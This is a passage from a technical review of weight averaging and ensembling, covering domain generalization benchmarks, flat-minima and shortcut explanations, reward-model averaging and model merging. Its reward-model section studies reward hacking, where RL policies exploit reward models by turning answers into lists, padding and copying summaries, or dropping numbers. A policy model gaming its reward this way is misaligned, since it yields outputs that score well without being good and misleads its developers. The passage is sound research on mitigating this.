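DiWA was still a standard baseline three years later. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) compares a new fine-tuning method with weight averages and ensembles of 18 models, on a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer. It notes that the averages and ensembles outperform ordinary training but require training several models.

Scores from different papers have become hard to compare. GMoE, a network that sends inputs to different specialised parts, scores 87.3% on PACS in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), below DiWA's 88.7%. However, ordinary training scores 83.8% in the same paper and 85.5% in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), which takes its baselines from earlier papers. This 1.7-point gap between baselines is larger than the 1.4-point gap between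 GMoE and DiWA.

Reproducing a baseline can change which method scores higher. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) gives published TerraIncognita scores of 46.1% for ordinary training and 47.6% for CORAL, both with a ResNet-50. In its own reproductions, ordinary training scored 49.0% and CORAL scored 41.6%. A half-point lead between methods from different papers is therefore very weak evidence that one is better. Comparisons among DiWA's own runs are more reliable because those runs share code, data splits and hyperparameter ranges.

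### Does pretraining already cover the test domains?

DomainBed holds out one domain during fine-tuning, but the network's pretraining data may have included similar images. A high score could then reflect the pretraining more than the fine-tuning method. This problem is most serious for networks such as CLIP, whose training images from the web include sketches, paintings and clip art. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP models on web data filtered to contain only natural images or only renditions, such as drawings. Their ability to generalize to other domains fell to about the level of ImageNet-trained models.

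Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested the objection directly on DomainBed in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* Using OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, they first measured how similar each test image was to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data. This similarity only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. Alignment, the cosine similarity between the pretrained network's representations of the image and of a caption naming its class, was a much better predictor. They then discarded the images with the lowest alignment scores, where many labels were wrong, and those with the highest, where the class name often appeared as text in the image. They divided the remaining images into a well-aligned and a poorly aligned group.

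The table gives mean accuracy in percent. MIRO is a method that keeps features close to the pretrained network's.

| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 | 72.2 |
| Average along one run | 79.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| MIRO and average along one run | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
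| Fine-tuning that includes the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, averaging weights along one run raised accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on the well-aligned images and 6.0 on the poorly aligned ones. This cut errors by 30% in the first group and 11% in the second. Averaging works better where the pretrained network already does well.

On well-aligned images, the averaged model was less accurate than the original OpenCLIP model on four of the five datasets. Much of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on these images therefore came from losing less of what the network had learned before fine-tuning. On poorly aligned images, it was more accurate than OpenCLIP on four of the five datasets, so averaging also preserved something useful that the network had learned from the training domains.

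Poor alignment doesn't prove that the pretraining data lacked similar images. Teterwak and colleagues found that objects in poorly aligned images tended to be smaller, which makes them harder to recognize regardless of the pretraining data. Even the model fine-tuned on the test domain was 15 points less accurate on these images.

Their experiments used averaging along one run and CLIP-style pretraining, so they don't settle how far the objection applies to DiWA. DiWA's ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, which makes sketches and paintings a more genuine test. Its gains were larger on these than on photographs, the opposite of what we would expect if DiWA mainly benefited from familiar kinds of image. With the linear-probe start, averaging 20 models instead of selecting one raised accuracy on PACS by 4.6 points for sketches, 3.3 for art paintings, 2.2 for cartoons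 and 0.9 for photographs. On OfficeHome it added 4.5 points for artworks, 3.4 for clip art and 1.3 each for product images and photographs. The single model already classified 97.4% of the PACS photographs correctly, which left little room for improvement, but there was much more room on OfficeHome's photographs, where its accuracy was 80.4%.

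## Do other explanations fit the evidence better?

Before DiWA, the leading explanation for why weight averaging works under distribution shift was that it finds flat minima. Lin and colleagues later proposed that averaging weakens the misleading features that individual models rely on.

### The case for flat minima

Cha and colleagues make the idea precise with a robust training loss, which is the highest loss at any point within a distance $\gamma$ of the weights:

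$$\hat{\mathcal E}_S^{\gamma}(\theta)=\max_{\|u\|\le\gamma}\hat{\mathcal E}_S(\theta+u).$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal E}_S$ is the average loss on the training data. At a sharp minimum the robust loss is much higher than the ordinary loss, and at a flat one the two are nearly equal. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\mathcal E_T(\theta)<\hat{\mathcal E}_S^{\gamma}(\theta)+\frac{1}{2I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(p_i,p_T)+\max_{k\le N}\sqrt{\frac{v_k\ln(m/v_k)+\ln(N/\delta)}{m}}.$$

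There are $I$ training domains and $m$ training images. $\mathrm{Div}$ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that two domains assign to the same set of inputs. The last term depends on $N$, the number of regions of size $\gamma$ needed to cover the weight space, and on $v_k$, a measure of each region's capacity to fit data. The proof assumes that the same labelling rule holds in every domain, so it does not cover correlation shift.

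The flatter of two solutions with the same training loss has the lower bound, but the bound is too loose to be informative on DomainBed. If the target domain is sketches and the training domains contain none, $\mathrm{Div}$ is close to its maximum of 2, and the second term alone is close to 1, the highest possible loss. The third term is even larger. A ResNet-50 has about 23 million weights, so even if the weight space were only twice as wide as $\gamma$, $\ln N$ would be about 16 million. With roughly 6,000 training images, as in PACS, the square root would exceed 50. Bounds for large networks are often this loose, so flatness may still matter, but the theorem is not evidence that it does.

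The informal argument is more persuasive. If a change of domain shifts the loss surface by a distance $s$ in weight space, the loss at a minimum with curvature $h$ rises by about $hs^2/2$. For a shift of 0.1, the loss rises by 0.01 when the curvature is 2 and by 0.04 when it is 8. For a shift of 0.3, the rises are 0.09 and 0.36. The advantage of the flatter minimum grows with the shift, as Cha and colleagues conjecture.

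Averaging gives flatter solutions if the region of low loss has a flat floor and steep sides. For a single weight $w$ with loss $w^4$, members at $w=1$ and $w=-1$ have a curvature of 12, while their average, at zero, has a curvature of 0. If the loss were $w^2$, averaging would still lower the loss, but the curvature would be 2 everywhere. Cha and colleagues plotted the loss on planes through three checkpoints from each PACS run. The ordinary solutions lay near the edge of a flat region and the averages near its centre, for both the training loss and the test loss.

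They also measured the average rise in loss at random points a fixed distance from the weights. SWAD had the smallest rise in every comparison on PACS. Better accuracy on the training domains doesn't fully explain SWAD's improvement under shift. CutMix, which trains on images pasted together from two others, raised accuracy on the training domains from 96.6% with ordinary training to 97.6%, but lowered it on the held-out domain from 85.3% to 83.8%. SWAD reached 97.7% and 87.1%.

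Flatness has a drawback as an explanation, because it depends on how a network's weights are scaled. In the two-weight network $f=abx$, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, so they have the same error on any data. If the correct output at $x=1$ is 1, the total curvature of the squared error is $2(a^2+b^2)$, which is 4 for the first pair and about 200 for the second. Comparisons of flatness therefore make sense only between networks trained in similar ways.

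### Does flatness offset the shift?

Ramé and colleagues raise three objections to the flatness account. One is that the bound adds the robust loss to the distance between domains, so greater flatness lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is large or small. In their own analysis, variance grows under diversity shift and averaging reduces it.

This is a fair criticism of the theorem, but it doesn't affect the informal argument, in which curvature and shift multiply. The PACS figures are inconclusive. SWAD improved on ordinary training by more on held-out domains (1.8 points) than on familiar ones (1.1 points), but it removed a smaller share of the errors on held-out domains (12%, compared with 32%).

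### Sharpness-aware minimization

The other two objections concern sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that directly optimizes for flatness. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. If flatness explained averaging's success, SAM should do about as well. The table gives DomainBed accuracies in percent from Cha and colleagues.

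| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| SAM | 85.8 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 64.5 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| SAM and SWAD | 87.1 | 78.5 | 69.9 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 65.5 |

SAM's mean is 2.4 points below SWAD's, and its 1.2-point lead over ordinary training is probably overstated, since the baseline scores come from earlier work. When Cha and colleagues reran ordinary training, with three times as many steps on DomainNet, they got a mean of 64.2%.

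The objection holds only if SAM's solutions are about as flat as the averaged ones, and the two papers report conflicting results. Ramé and colleagues trained on three OfficeHome domains and measured the trace of the loss's Hessian $H$, which adds up the curvature in every direction. SAM's solutions were at least comparable in flatness to those from averaging along one run, on both the training domains and the held-out artworks. On PACS, however, Cha and colleagues found both SWA and SWAD flatter than SAM. They measured the mean rise in loss at distance $\gamma$ from the solution. At very small distances this is equivalent to measuring the trace, because the rise is $\gamma^2\operatorname{tr}(H)/2d$ for a network with $d$ weights. The conflict must therefore come from larger distances, or from differences in the data and training.

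The third objection is that adding SAM to averaging makes the result flatter but less accurate. On familiar data the two can work well together. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (Kaddour, Silva and colleagues, 2022) compared them on 42 tasks, none of which tested domain generalization. For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, the curvature in the steepest direction was 673 after ordinary training, 265 with SWA, 237 with SAM and 117 with both. Accuracy rose as curvature fell, by 1.6 points with SWA, 1.8 with SAM and 2.2 with both.

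Under distribution shift, the flattest solution was no longer the most accurate. On DomainBed, adding SAM lowered SWAD's mean accuracy from 66.9% to 65.5%. Two thirds of that drop came from TerraIncognita, where SAM did poorly even on its own. Cha and colleagues also used SAM's default settings in the combination without searching for better ones, which put SAM at a disadvantage. Kaddour and colleagues note that SAM's performance depends strongly on the size of its uphill step.

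Ramé and colleagues repeated the test with separate runs on OfficeHome's artworks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Without SAM | With SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Selected single model | 62.9 | 63.5 |
| Greedy average of up to 20 | 66.7 | 65.4 |
| Uniform average of 20 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Uniform average of 60 | 67.7 | 67.4 |

SAM slightly improved the single model and made all three averages slightly worse. The uniform average of 20 models scored 0.6 points lower with SAM, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2.

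Both groups of researchers suggest that SAM makes the members more alike. Ramé and colleagues found that two checkpoints from a SAM run had a much lower ratio of different to shared mistakes than two from an ordinary run. But they compared checkpoints within single runs, so this is only indirect evidence about the separate runs in the table.

Lower diversity also isn't enough to make an average worse. In the earlier numerical example, with a variance of 0.09 and a covariance of 0.03, the expected error was 0.13 for one model and 0.073 for an ensemble of twenty. Suppose SAM reduced the variance to 0.07 and changed nothing else. The members would disagree less, but the ensemble's error would still fall slightly, to 0.072. If the covariance also rose to 0.05, a single model's error would fall from 0.13 to 0.11 while the ensemble's rose from 0.073 to 0.091, which matches the pattern in the table.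 SAM must therefore have increased the error that members share or widened the ensemble gap, and neither paper measured these separately.

### Is flatness refuted or only insufficient?

The SAM results suggest that flatness alone isn't enough to match the accuracy that averaging achieves. Flatness may still contribute, since the averaged models in these experiments were flat too.

Prediction ensembles provide a stronger argument against flatness as the main cause. An ensemble has no single position in weight space, and its members are no flatter than usual. Yet on DomainBed the ensemble of 20 models was about as accurate as their weight average, and both clearly beat a selected single model. Flatness can't explain the ensemble's improvement, and since the averaged model behaves much like the ensemble, most of its improvement doesn't need a separate explanation.

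Averaging has also helped in one case without making the solution flatter by the measure used. Kaddour and colleagues trained a graph network to summarize Python code. The curvature in the steepest direction was 16.65 after ordinary training and 16.79 with SWA, but SWA raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by at least 0.7 points for both networks they tested on that dataset. SAM lowered the curvature to 11.31 and improved the score less. This was a single dataset, and the steepest direction is only one of millions, but if flatness alone explained the gains, SAM should have improved the score more than SWA did.

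SAM and SWA don't consistently help on the same tasks, although we would expect them to if both worked mainly through flatness. On ten language tasks, SAM gave the best result on seven and SWA on none. On twelve graph tasks, SWA improved on ordinary training in ten and SAM in four. In the two cases that Kaddour and colleagues examined closely, SWA stayed in the same low-loss region as the ordinary solution, while SAM reached a different region, separated from the first by a barrier.

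Flatness could still affect the gap between the averaged model and the ensemble, because only the averaged model is a point on the loss surface. But according to the loss approximation in *Model soups*, the averaged model does better relative to the ensemble when the loss curves upwards between the members, so a completely flat path would give it no advantage.

### Members that rely on different shortcuts

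Lin and colleagues attribute averaging's success to the features that the member models use. In their example, a classifier has to distinguish dogs, cows and camels. In the training images, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One member uses the animal's shape and the background, and another uses its shape and fur. The test image shows a brown dog on grass.

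| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Two members can both be wrong while the average of their scores is right, but only if there are at least three classes. With two classes, if both members prefer the wrong one, so does their average.

The benefit can be large in their two-layer model. Suppose each member uses two invariant features, which always indicate the right class, and three spurious ones. On the target data, each spurious feature points to either of the two wrong classes with probability $p/3$. A member is wrong if all three spurious features point to the same wrong class. If two point to one wrong class and the third to the other, it has to guess between two equally good candidates. Its error rate is therefore

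$$2\Big(\frac p3\Big)^3+\frac12\cdot6\Big(\frac p3\Big)^3=\frac{5p^3}{27},$$

which is 13.5% at $p=0.9$. If another member uses five entirely different features, averaging the two reduces the error rate to 2.7%, because more spurious features now have to agree on the same wrong class. In the corresponding simulations, each member was 86.6% accurate and the averaged model 97.4%. When the members shared one invariant and one spurious feature, the averaged model's accuracy was only 94.3%.

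Lin and colleagues then tested neural networks on modified MNIST digits. In MultiColorMNIST, 32 coloured patches surround each digit, and each patch's colour perfectly predicts the label in the training data. In the target data, each patch independently takes a random colour with probability $p$. In SingleColorMNIST, all the patches have the same colour, so there is only one shortcut. The table gives accuracy in percent at $p=0.8$ for prediction ensembles of networks with different random starts.

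| Networks | MultiColorMNIST | SingleColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 27.8 |
| 4 | 62.0 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 63.5 | 27.7 |
| 16 | 64.9 | 27.8 |

When many shortcuts were available, the networks relied on different ones, and combining the networks helped. Combining them didn't help when there was only one shortcut, as on Colored MNIST, and they all learned it. These experiments don't test weight averaging, which Lin and colleagues left for future work because they had no suitable pretrained model. Networks fine-tuned from a common start may also share more shortcuts than networks trained from different random weights.

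Lin and colleagues' evidence on weight averaging comes from WiSE-FT, which averages the original CLIP model with a fine-tuned version. They counted the images that the averaged model got right although both of these models got them wrong. There were many more of these than images that both models got right and the average got wrong (about 0.5% of each dataset), especially on shifted data. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions, the difference between the two counts was larger than the averaged model's improvement over the better of the two models. On images that only one of the two got right, the averaged model did worse than the better model, which they attribute to the fine-tuned model's overconfidence.

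These corrections show that the originals make different mistakes, but they don't show that spurious features cause those mistakes. With 1,000 classes, there are many reasons why two models can both rank the right class second but disagree about which wrong class comes first. Lin and colleagues also provide maps of the image regions each model uses, and these maps do differ between the originals.

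### Does this contradict the claim about bias?

Averaging can correct a mistake that every member makes without changing the bias. In the example with the brown dog, let the correct output be (1, 0, 0), and suppose that each run is equally likely to learn the background or the fur. The average prediction is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so the squared bias is $0.36+0.09+0.09=0.54$. The variance is 0.18, so a single member's squared error is 0.72. A very large ensemble removes the variance, which leaves a squared error of 0.54. This is only a quarter lower than a single member's, but accuracy on this image rises from 0% to 100%.

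The apparent conflict arises partly because "bias" has two meanings. Lin and colleagues count reliance on spurious features as a kind of bias and argue that ensembles make it less likely to cause failure. In the decomposition, shortcuts that only some runs learn also add to the variance, which averaging reduces.

WiSE-FT also falls outside the rule that averaging leaves bias unchanged, because its two models aren't identically distributed and their biases can partly cancel.

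Ramé and colleagues also make a broader claim, that weight averaging can't handle correlation shift. Lin and colleagues' results contradict it if it covers every such shift. In MultiColorMNIST, the relation between the spurious features and the label changes, and sixteen networks together were still 15.5 points more accurate than one. Averaging can help with correlation shift when members rely on different shortcuts, but checkpoints from a single run probably share most of their shortcuts. On an ImageNet test of reliance on backgrounds, Cha and colleagues found that SWAD, which averages such checkpoints, raised accuracy only from 8.7% to 11.8%.

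Lin and colleagues also object that the decomposition can't explain why an averaged model differs from an ensemble. The locality term limits the size of the difference but not its direction, whereas their own model predicts the direction from the features that members share. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also gives shared components a central role, but it doesn't make the distinction between useful and misleading ones that Lin and colleagues' prediction depends on.

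### Which observations would separate the explanations?

The SAM experiment on OfficeHome could distinguish the flatness explanation from the diversity explanation if it also included prediction ensembles, but Ramé and colleagues report SAM's effect only on single models and weight averages. If SAM hurt the ensemble as much as the weight average, the cause would be errors that the members share. If it hurt only the weight average, the cause would have to be a change in the gap between the weight average and the ensemble. The flatness explanation would gain support if, among sets of members with equally accurate ensembles, flatter weight averages had lower target error.

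A test of whether averaging helps more under larger shifts would be less informative if it measured only accuracy. On MultiColorMNIST, combining sixteen networks raised accuracy by 15.1 points at $p=0.7$, 16.6 at $p=0.75$ and only 7.7 at $p=0.9$. As the shift grows, even the average prediction favors a wrong class for more images. Squared error would show whether the variance was still growing.

To test Lin and colleagues' account, researchers could pretrain a network on digits with random patch colours, then fine-tune copies of it on data in which different patches predict the label, controlling how many shortcuts the members share. The two-layer model predicts that as the members share more misleading patches, the weight average's advantage over the ensemble will shrink and eventually reverse. The decomposition does not predict which of the two will perform better.

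## Does the analysis hold for language models and reward models?

Most of the experiments so far used image classifiers. For language models, some of the clearest evidence comes from reward models, which developers use to train other language models.

### Reward models and reward hacking

A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, as a score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Developers fine-tune it on pairs of responses in which a person or another language model has marked the better one. The usual training loss takes the probability that $y^+$ is better than $y^-$ to be

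$$\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Developers then use the scores to improve a second language model, called the policy. They can train the policy by reinforcement learning to write responses that score highly, or use best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

Reward hacking occurs when the policy earns high scores for responses that aren't correspondingly good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a problem of distribution shift. The policy's responses differ from the pairs that the reward model trained on, and optimization favours responses that the reward model overrates. A reward model can therefore be accurate on its validation data and still be inaccurate on the policy's responses.

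### Averaging reward models

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) applied DiWA's recipe to reward models in *WARM*. They fine-tuned ten small PaLM models to score summaries of Reddit posts, using preference labels from a larger PaLM model. All ten shared the same pretraining and began with the same final layer, which the researchers had first trained on its own. The runs differed in data order, learning rate (three values) and dropout rate (two values), and some started from earlier checkpoints of the supervised fine-tuning that came before reward training.

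The first-order argument applies directly to reward models, because it concerns a single number in a network's output and a reward model outputs only one. The clean-label experiments are consistent with this. On 92,000 comparisons between summaries from other models, the weight average and the ensemble of two reward models had almost the same accuracy. All scores were between about 75.8% and 76.5%. Both combinations beat the mean accuracy of the individual models, and the gain was larger when those models differed more. Combining two checkpoints from one run gave lower results, so the final recipe uses only the last checkpoint of each run.

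Testing reward models on choices between two summaries may understate the value of combining them, because when two models both prefer the worse summary, their mean score is also higher for it. With best-of-$N$ sampling, two models can favour different bad responses, and their mean score can still be highest for a good one.

### Noisy labels separate averaging from ensembling

Human preference data contain many inconsistent labels. To imitate this, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, then tested the weight average against the ensemble on four sets of comparisons. The accuracies in the table are approximate and come from one pair of reward models with the same hyperparameters.

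| Comparisons | Accuracy (%) | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| Training data with swapped labels | 45–49 | Ensemble, by a wide margin |
| Training data with correct labels | 89–90 | Ensemble |
| Validation data | 77–78 | Weight average, slightly |
| Out-of-distribution data | 71–72 | Weight average |

For the swapped labels, accuracy means agreement with the wrong answer, so lower is better. A model with 77% validation accuracy would agree with about 23% of the swapped labels if it hadn't memorized any of them, but these models agreed with nearly half. The weight average memorized less than the ensemble, and less than its members did on average. Other pairs showed the same pattern, with differences between the two methods ranging from about 6 percentage points in the ensemble's favour to about 2 in the weight average's.

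The variance and covariance terms can't explain the weight average's advantage over the ensemble, since they are the same for both methods. All the members trained on the same swapped labels, so they share much of the resulting error, and ensembling doesn't remove the shared part. The advantage has to come from the locality term, whose sign the decomposition doesn't predict.

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues explain the sign with a version of Lin and colleagues' two-layer model. Each run learns feature $j$ with probability $p_j$. Its weights for that feature are (1, 1) if it learns the feature and (0, 0) otherwise. In a very large ensemble, the feature has strength $p_j$, the share of runs that learned it. Weight averaging takes the mean of each layer separately, so the feature's strength is the product of the two means, $p_j^2$.

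For a finite number of members, the expected strength in the weight average is

$$p_j^2+\frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{M}.$$

The table compares a feature that 90% of runs learn with one that only 20% learn, such as a detail that happens to identify a few mislabelled examples.

| Combination | Common feature | Rare feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of any size | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| Average of 2 | 0.855 | 0.12 | 7.1 |
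| Average of 6 | 0.825 | 0.067 | 12.4 |
| Average of 10 | 0.819 | 0.056 | 14.6 |
| Limit for large $M$ | 0.81 | 0.04 | 20.3 |

The ensemble's strength exceeds that of the weight-averaged model by $(1-1/M)\,p_j(1-p_j)$. This equals the earlier second-order formula for the expected difference between the two methods, because $p_j(1-p_j)$ is the covariance of the two weights. The theory therefore describes the locality term.

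It has some weak points. The first-order argument needs the members to be close together in weight space, but a feature that is either fully present or fully absent puts them far apart. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues also note that with $L$ layers the strength would be $p_j^L$. With ten layers, a feature that 90% of runs learn would keep only 35% of its strength, which seems far too severe for real networks. Like Lin and colleagues' version, the formula also favours common features whether or not they are useful.

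The reduced memorization may also have a simpler explanation. The average of several fine-tuned models lies closer to their shared starting point than the models do. If two models have moved equally far in directions 60° apart, their average has moved only 87% as far. Moving a single reward model back toward its starting point by the same proportion might also reduce its memorization of swapped labels. Comparing such a model with the weight average would show how much of the effect depends on combining different runs.

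### Does averaging reduce reward hacking?

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues then trained policies against the different reward models, using clean labels in the main experiment. They scored the policies throughout training with a larger, separately pretrained reward model. The scores rose and then collapsed, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. Averaging more reward models delayed the collapse. The policy trained with six averaged reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against the policy trained with the best single one, as judged by the large PaLM model that had labelled the training data.

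That figure doesn't compare averaging with ensembling. The only ensemble in the reinforcement-learning experiments had two members, to save computing resources. Averaging the weights of the same two models gave clearly better policies than ensembling them, both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels swapped.

The weight average and the ensemble have almost equal accuracy as reward models but produce very different policies. This is probably because accuracy was measured on a fixed set of summaries, while reinforcement learning searches for summaries with high scores. The two reward models can differ little on average but a lot on the unusual summaries that a policy finds. The policies also drift toward different summaries, because each is trained with its own reward model. The four-term decomposition assumes one target distribution $p_T$ for both methods, so it doesn't account for this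 dependence on the reward model.

The way the models were selected may also have helped. The researchers ranked the ten reward models by accuracy on the out-of-distribution comparisons and averaged the best ones. DomainBed's rules would not allow this selection method, but the researchers chose the best single model in the same way, so the comparison is fair. Averaging all ten models delayed reward hacking more than averaging six, but it didn't raise the best win rate. They suspect this is because the last four models were less accurate.

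In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), weight averages and ensembles of reward models performed about equally, except when the policy had moved a moderate distance from its starting point. The members came from successive rounds of preference collection and had trained on clearly different data, so they weren't identically distributed, whereas WARM's members nearly are. The result suggests that WARM's advantage over ensembles depends on the setting.

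### Errors that all the reward models share

Averaging can't correct an error that every member makes, and a shared pretrained network is one source of such errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of sharing a pretrained network by varying the pretraining. They pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On data from the training distribution, the 25 models were almost equally accurate (71.4% for summaries at the largest size, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points).

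The reward models differed more once a policy had been optimized against one of them. For each prompt, Eisenstein and colleagues drew 64 summaries, picked the summary with the highest score from one reward model, and scored that summary with the others. The table gives the mean scores.

| Size of reward model | Score from the model that chose | Models with the same pretraining | Models with different pretraining |
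|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million weights | 1.991 | 1.914 | 1.708 |
| 770 million weights | 2.907 | 2.744 | 2.348 |
| 3 billion weights | 2.881 | 2.631 | 2.349 |

At the largest size, the model that chose the summary rated it 0.532 higher than models with different pretraining did. Models with the same pretraining shared 0.282 of that excess, or 53%, compared with about 70% at the two smaller sizes. Averaging many fine-tuning runs from one pretrained network would not remove this shared part. It corresponds to the covariance if the analysis treats the pretrained network as random, and to the bias if it holds the network fixed. The table can't show errors that all 25 models share.

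The two kinds of ensemble performed accordingly. At the largest size, summaries picked from 64 candidates by a single reward model beat the policy's ordinary output 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble of five fine-tuning runs from one pretrained network and 90.0% for an ensemble of five separately pretrained models. On a dialogue task with 32 candidates, the three figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. The judge was an even larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of their errors. Ensembles also beat single models under a second judge not trained on those preferences, but on the dialogue task the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly.

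The earlier numerical example shows how shared error leads an ensemble to select overrated responses. Suppose 64 responses are equally good, and a reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with variance 0.09, of which 0.03 is shared by all members of the ensemble. The highest-scoring response is then the most overrated one, with an average error of about 2.3 standard deviations. A single reward model therefore overrates its choice by about 0.70, and an ensemble of five by 0.48. Even an ensemble with unlimited members would overrate its choice by 0.41.

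Separate pretraining didn't remove every shared error either. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning, they found several kinds of reward hacking that affected the ensemble as much as its members:

- In the dialogue task, about half of the policy's answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the post.
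- In a news task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

In WARM's terms, these are features with $p_j$ close to 1, so averaging the weights would preserve them too. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give the example of reward models that all judge summaries mainly by their length.

More careful preference training doesn't necessarily remove the biases a reward model inherits from its original language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama systematically favour different values from those built on Gemma, and traced the differences to the original language models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled the source and amount of preference data. Ten reward models fine-tuned from Llama would presumably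 share the same biases.

Weight averaging needs a shared start to keep the members close enough to average, but that start also gives them errors in common. An ensemble can avoid this problem by combining separately pretrained models, whose weights generally can't be averaged. Distillation can then produce a single network by training a new model to imitate the ensemble. *Pre-training under infinite compute* uses distillation instead of merging for separately pretrained language models.

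### Language models fine-tuned for the same task

For ordinary fine-tuned language models, recent gains from averaging the weights of runs that share one recipe have been small. *Altair-Nidhogg* trained its multiple-choice model with four seeds and averaged every set of two, three or four of them, which gave 11 averages. On 743 questions, averaging did not reduce accuracy, but it did not measurably improve on the individual models either.

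*Project Greenhouse* (2026) averaged the weights of four fine-tuning runs of a model that ranks search results. The averaged model scored 0.641 on one group of test collections and 0.547 on another, on a scale from 0 to 1 for the quality of the top ten results. These scores were 0.001 and 0.003 above the mean score of the four runs, while the standard deviation between runs was about 0.003. However, the averaged model beat all four runs on the second group.

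The decomposition predicts small gains here. Apart from the locality term, averaging can reduce the squared error by at most $\text{var}-\text{cov}$, which is small when runs hardly differ. Three of the four search models used the same random seed, and neither study varied the hyperparameters as DiWA and WARM deliberately do.

Averaging might help more on language tasks where accuracy varies more between seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models with five seeds on standard language benchmarks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 3.6 points on COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, but only 0.3 points on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. These figures are only a rough guide to the variance in the decomposition, because accuracy also fluctuates more on a small test set, and two runs can have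 equal accuracy while disagreeing on many answers.

### How long should the members train?

Longer training usually lowers bias on the training task and eventually raises variance. Random forests exploit this by averaging the predictions of overfitted decision trees. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler of Amazon tested whether merging language models also works better when the individual models are overfitted.

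They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights separately on five domains, using 10,000 training examples for each: mathematics, code, following instructions, multilingual questions and safety. They used low-rank adapters, which restrict the change in each weight matrix to a small number of directions. They saved checkpoints from $0.25\,T^*$ to $5\,T^*$, where $T^*$ is the number of steps that minimizes a model's validation loss, and merged the five specialists at each stage.

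Simple averaging did best with undertrained specialists, mostly those trained for 0.25 to 0.75 of $T^*$. By $5\,T^*$ its mean accuracy had fallen by 14 to 23 points. With the largest model, accuracy on mathematics fell from 64.8% at $0.25\,T^*$ to 20.3% at $5\,T^*$. TIES, which discards the smallest changes to the weights and resolves conflicts in direction among the rest, did best between 1.5 and 5 times $T^*$, where its mean accuracy was 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than at $T^*$. DARE, which drops changes at random before TIES merges the remainder, also did better with longer training, but its results varied less.

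The table gives mean accuracy in percent over the four domains other than safety. Task arithmetic adds the specialists' weight changes after multiplying them by a tuned constant. The "best" columns use a separately chosen training length for each domain, so they don't describe any single merged model.

| Method | 0.8B at $T^*$ | 0.8B best | 4B at $T^*$ | 4B best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 20.6 | 23.6 | 48.1 | 54.7 |
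| Greedy selection | 24.3 | 27.3 | 56.3 | 61.1 |
| Task arithmetic | 28.7 | 30.9 | 58.2 | 62.3 |
| TIES | 28.6 | 31.1 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| DARE and TIES | 28.1 | 29.1 | 51.5 | 55.1 |

Kozodoi and colleagues' accuracy figures don't support their conclusion that overtraining combined with TIES or DARE gives the best merged models at every size. Task arithmetic and greedy selection were both more accurate than TIES at 2 billion and 4 billion weights. (The table omits the 2-billion model because its published scores for simple averaging at $T^*$ are identical to the smallest model's, probably through a copying error.) TIES was better on safety. The largest model merged with TIES refused up to 68.5% of harmful requests, compared with at most 25.5% after simple averaging.

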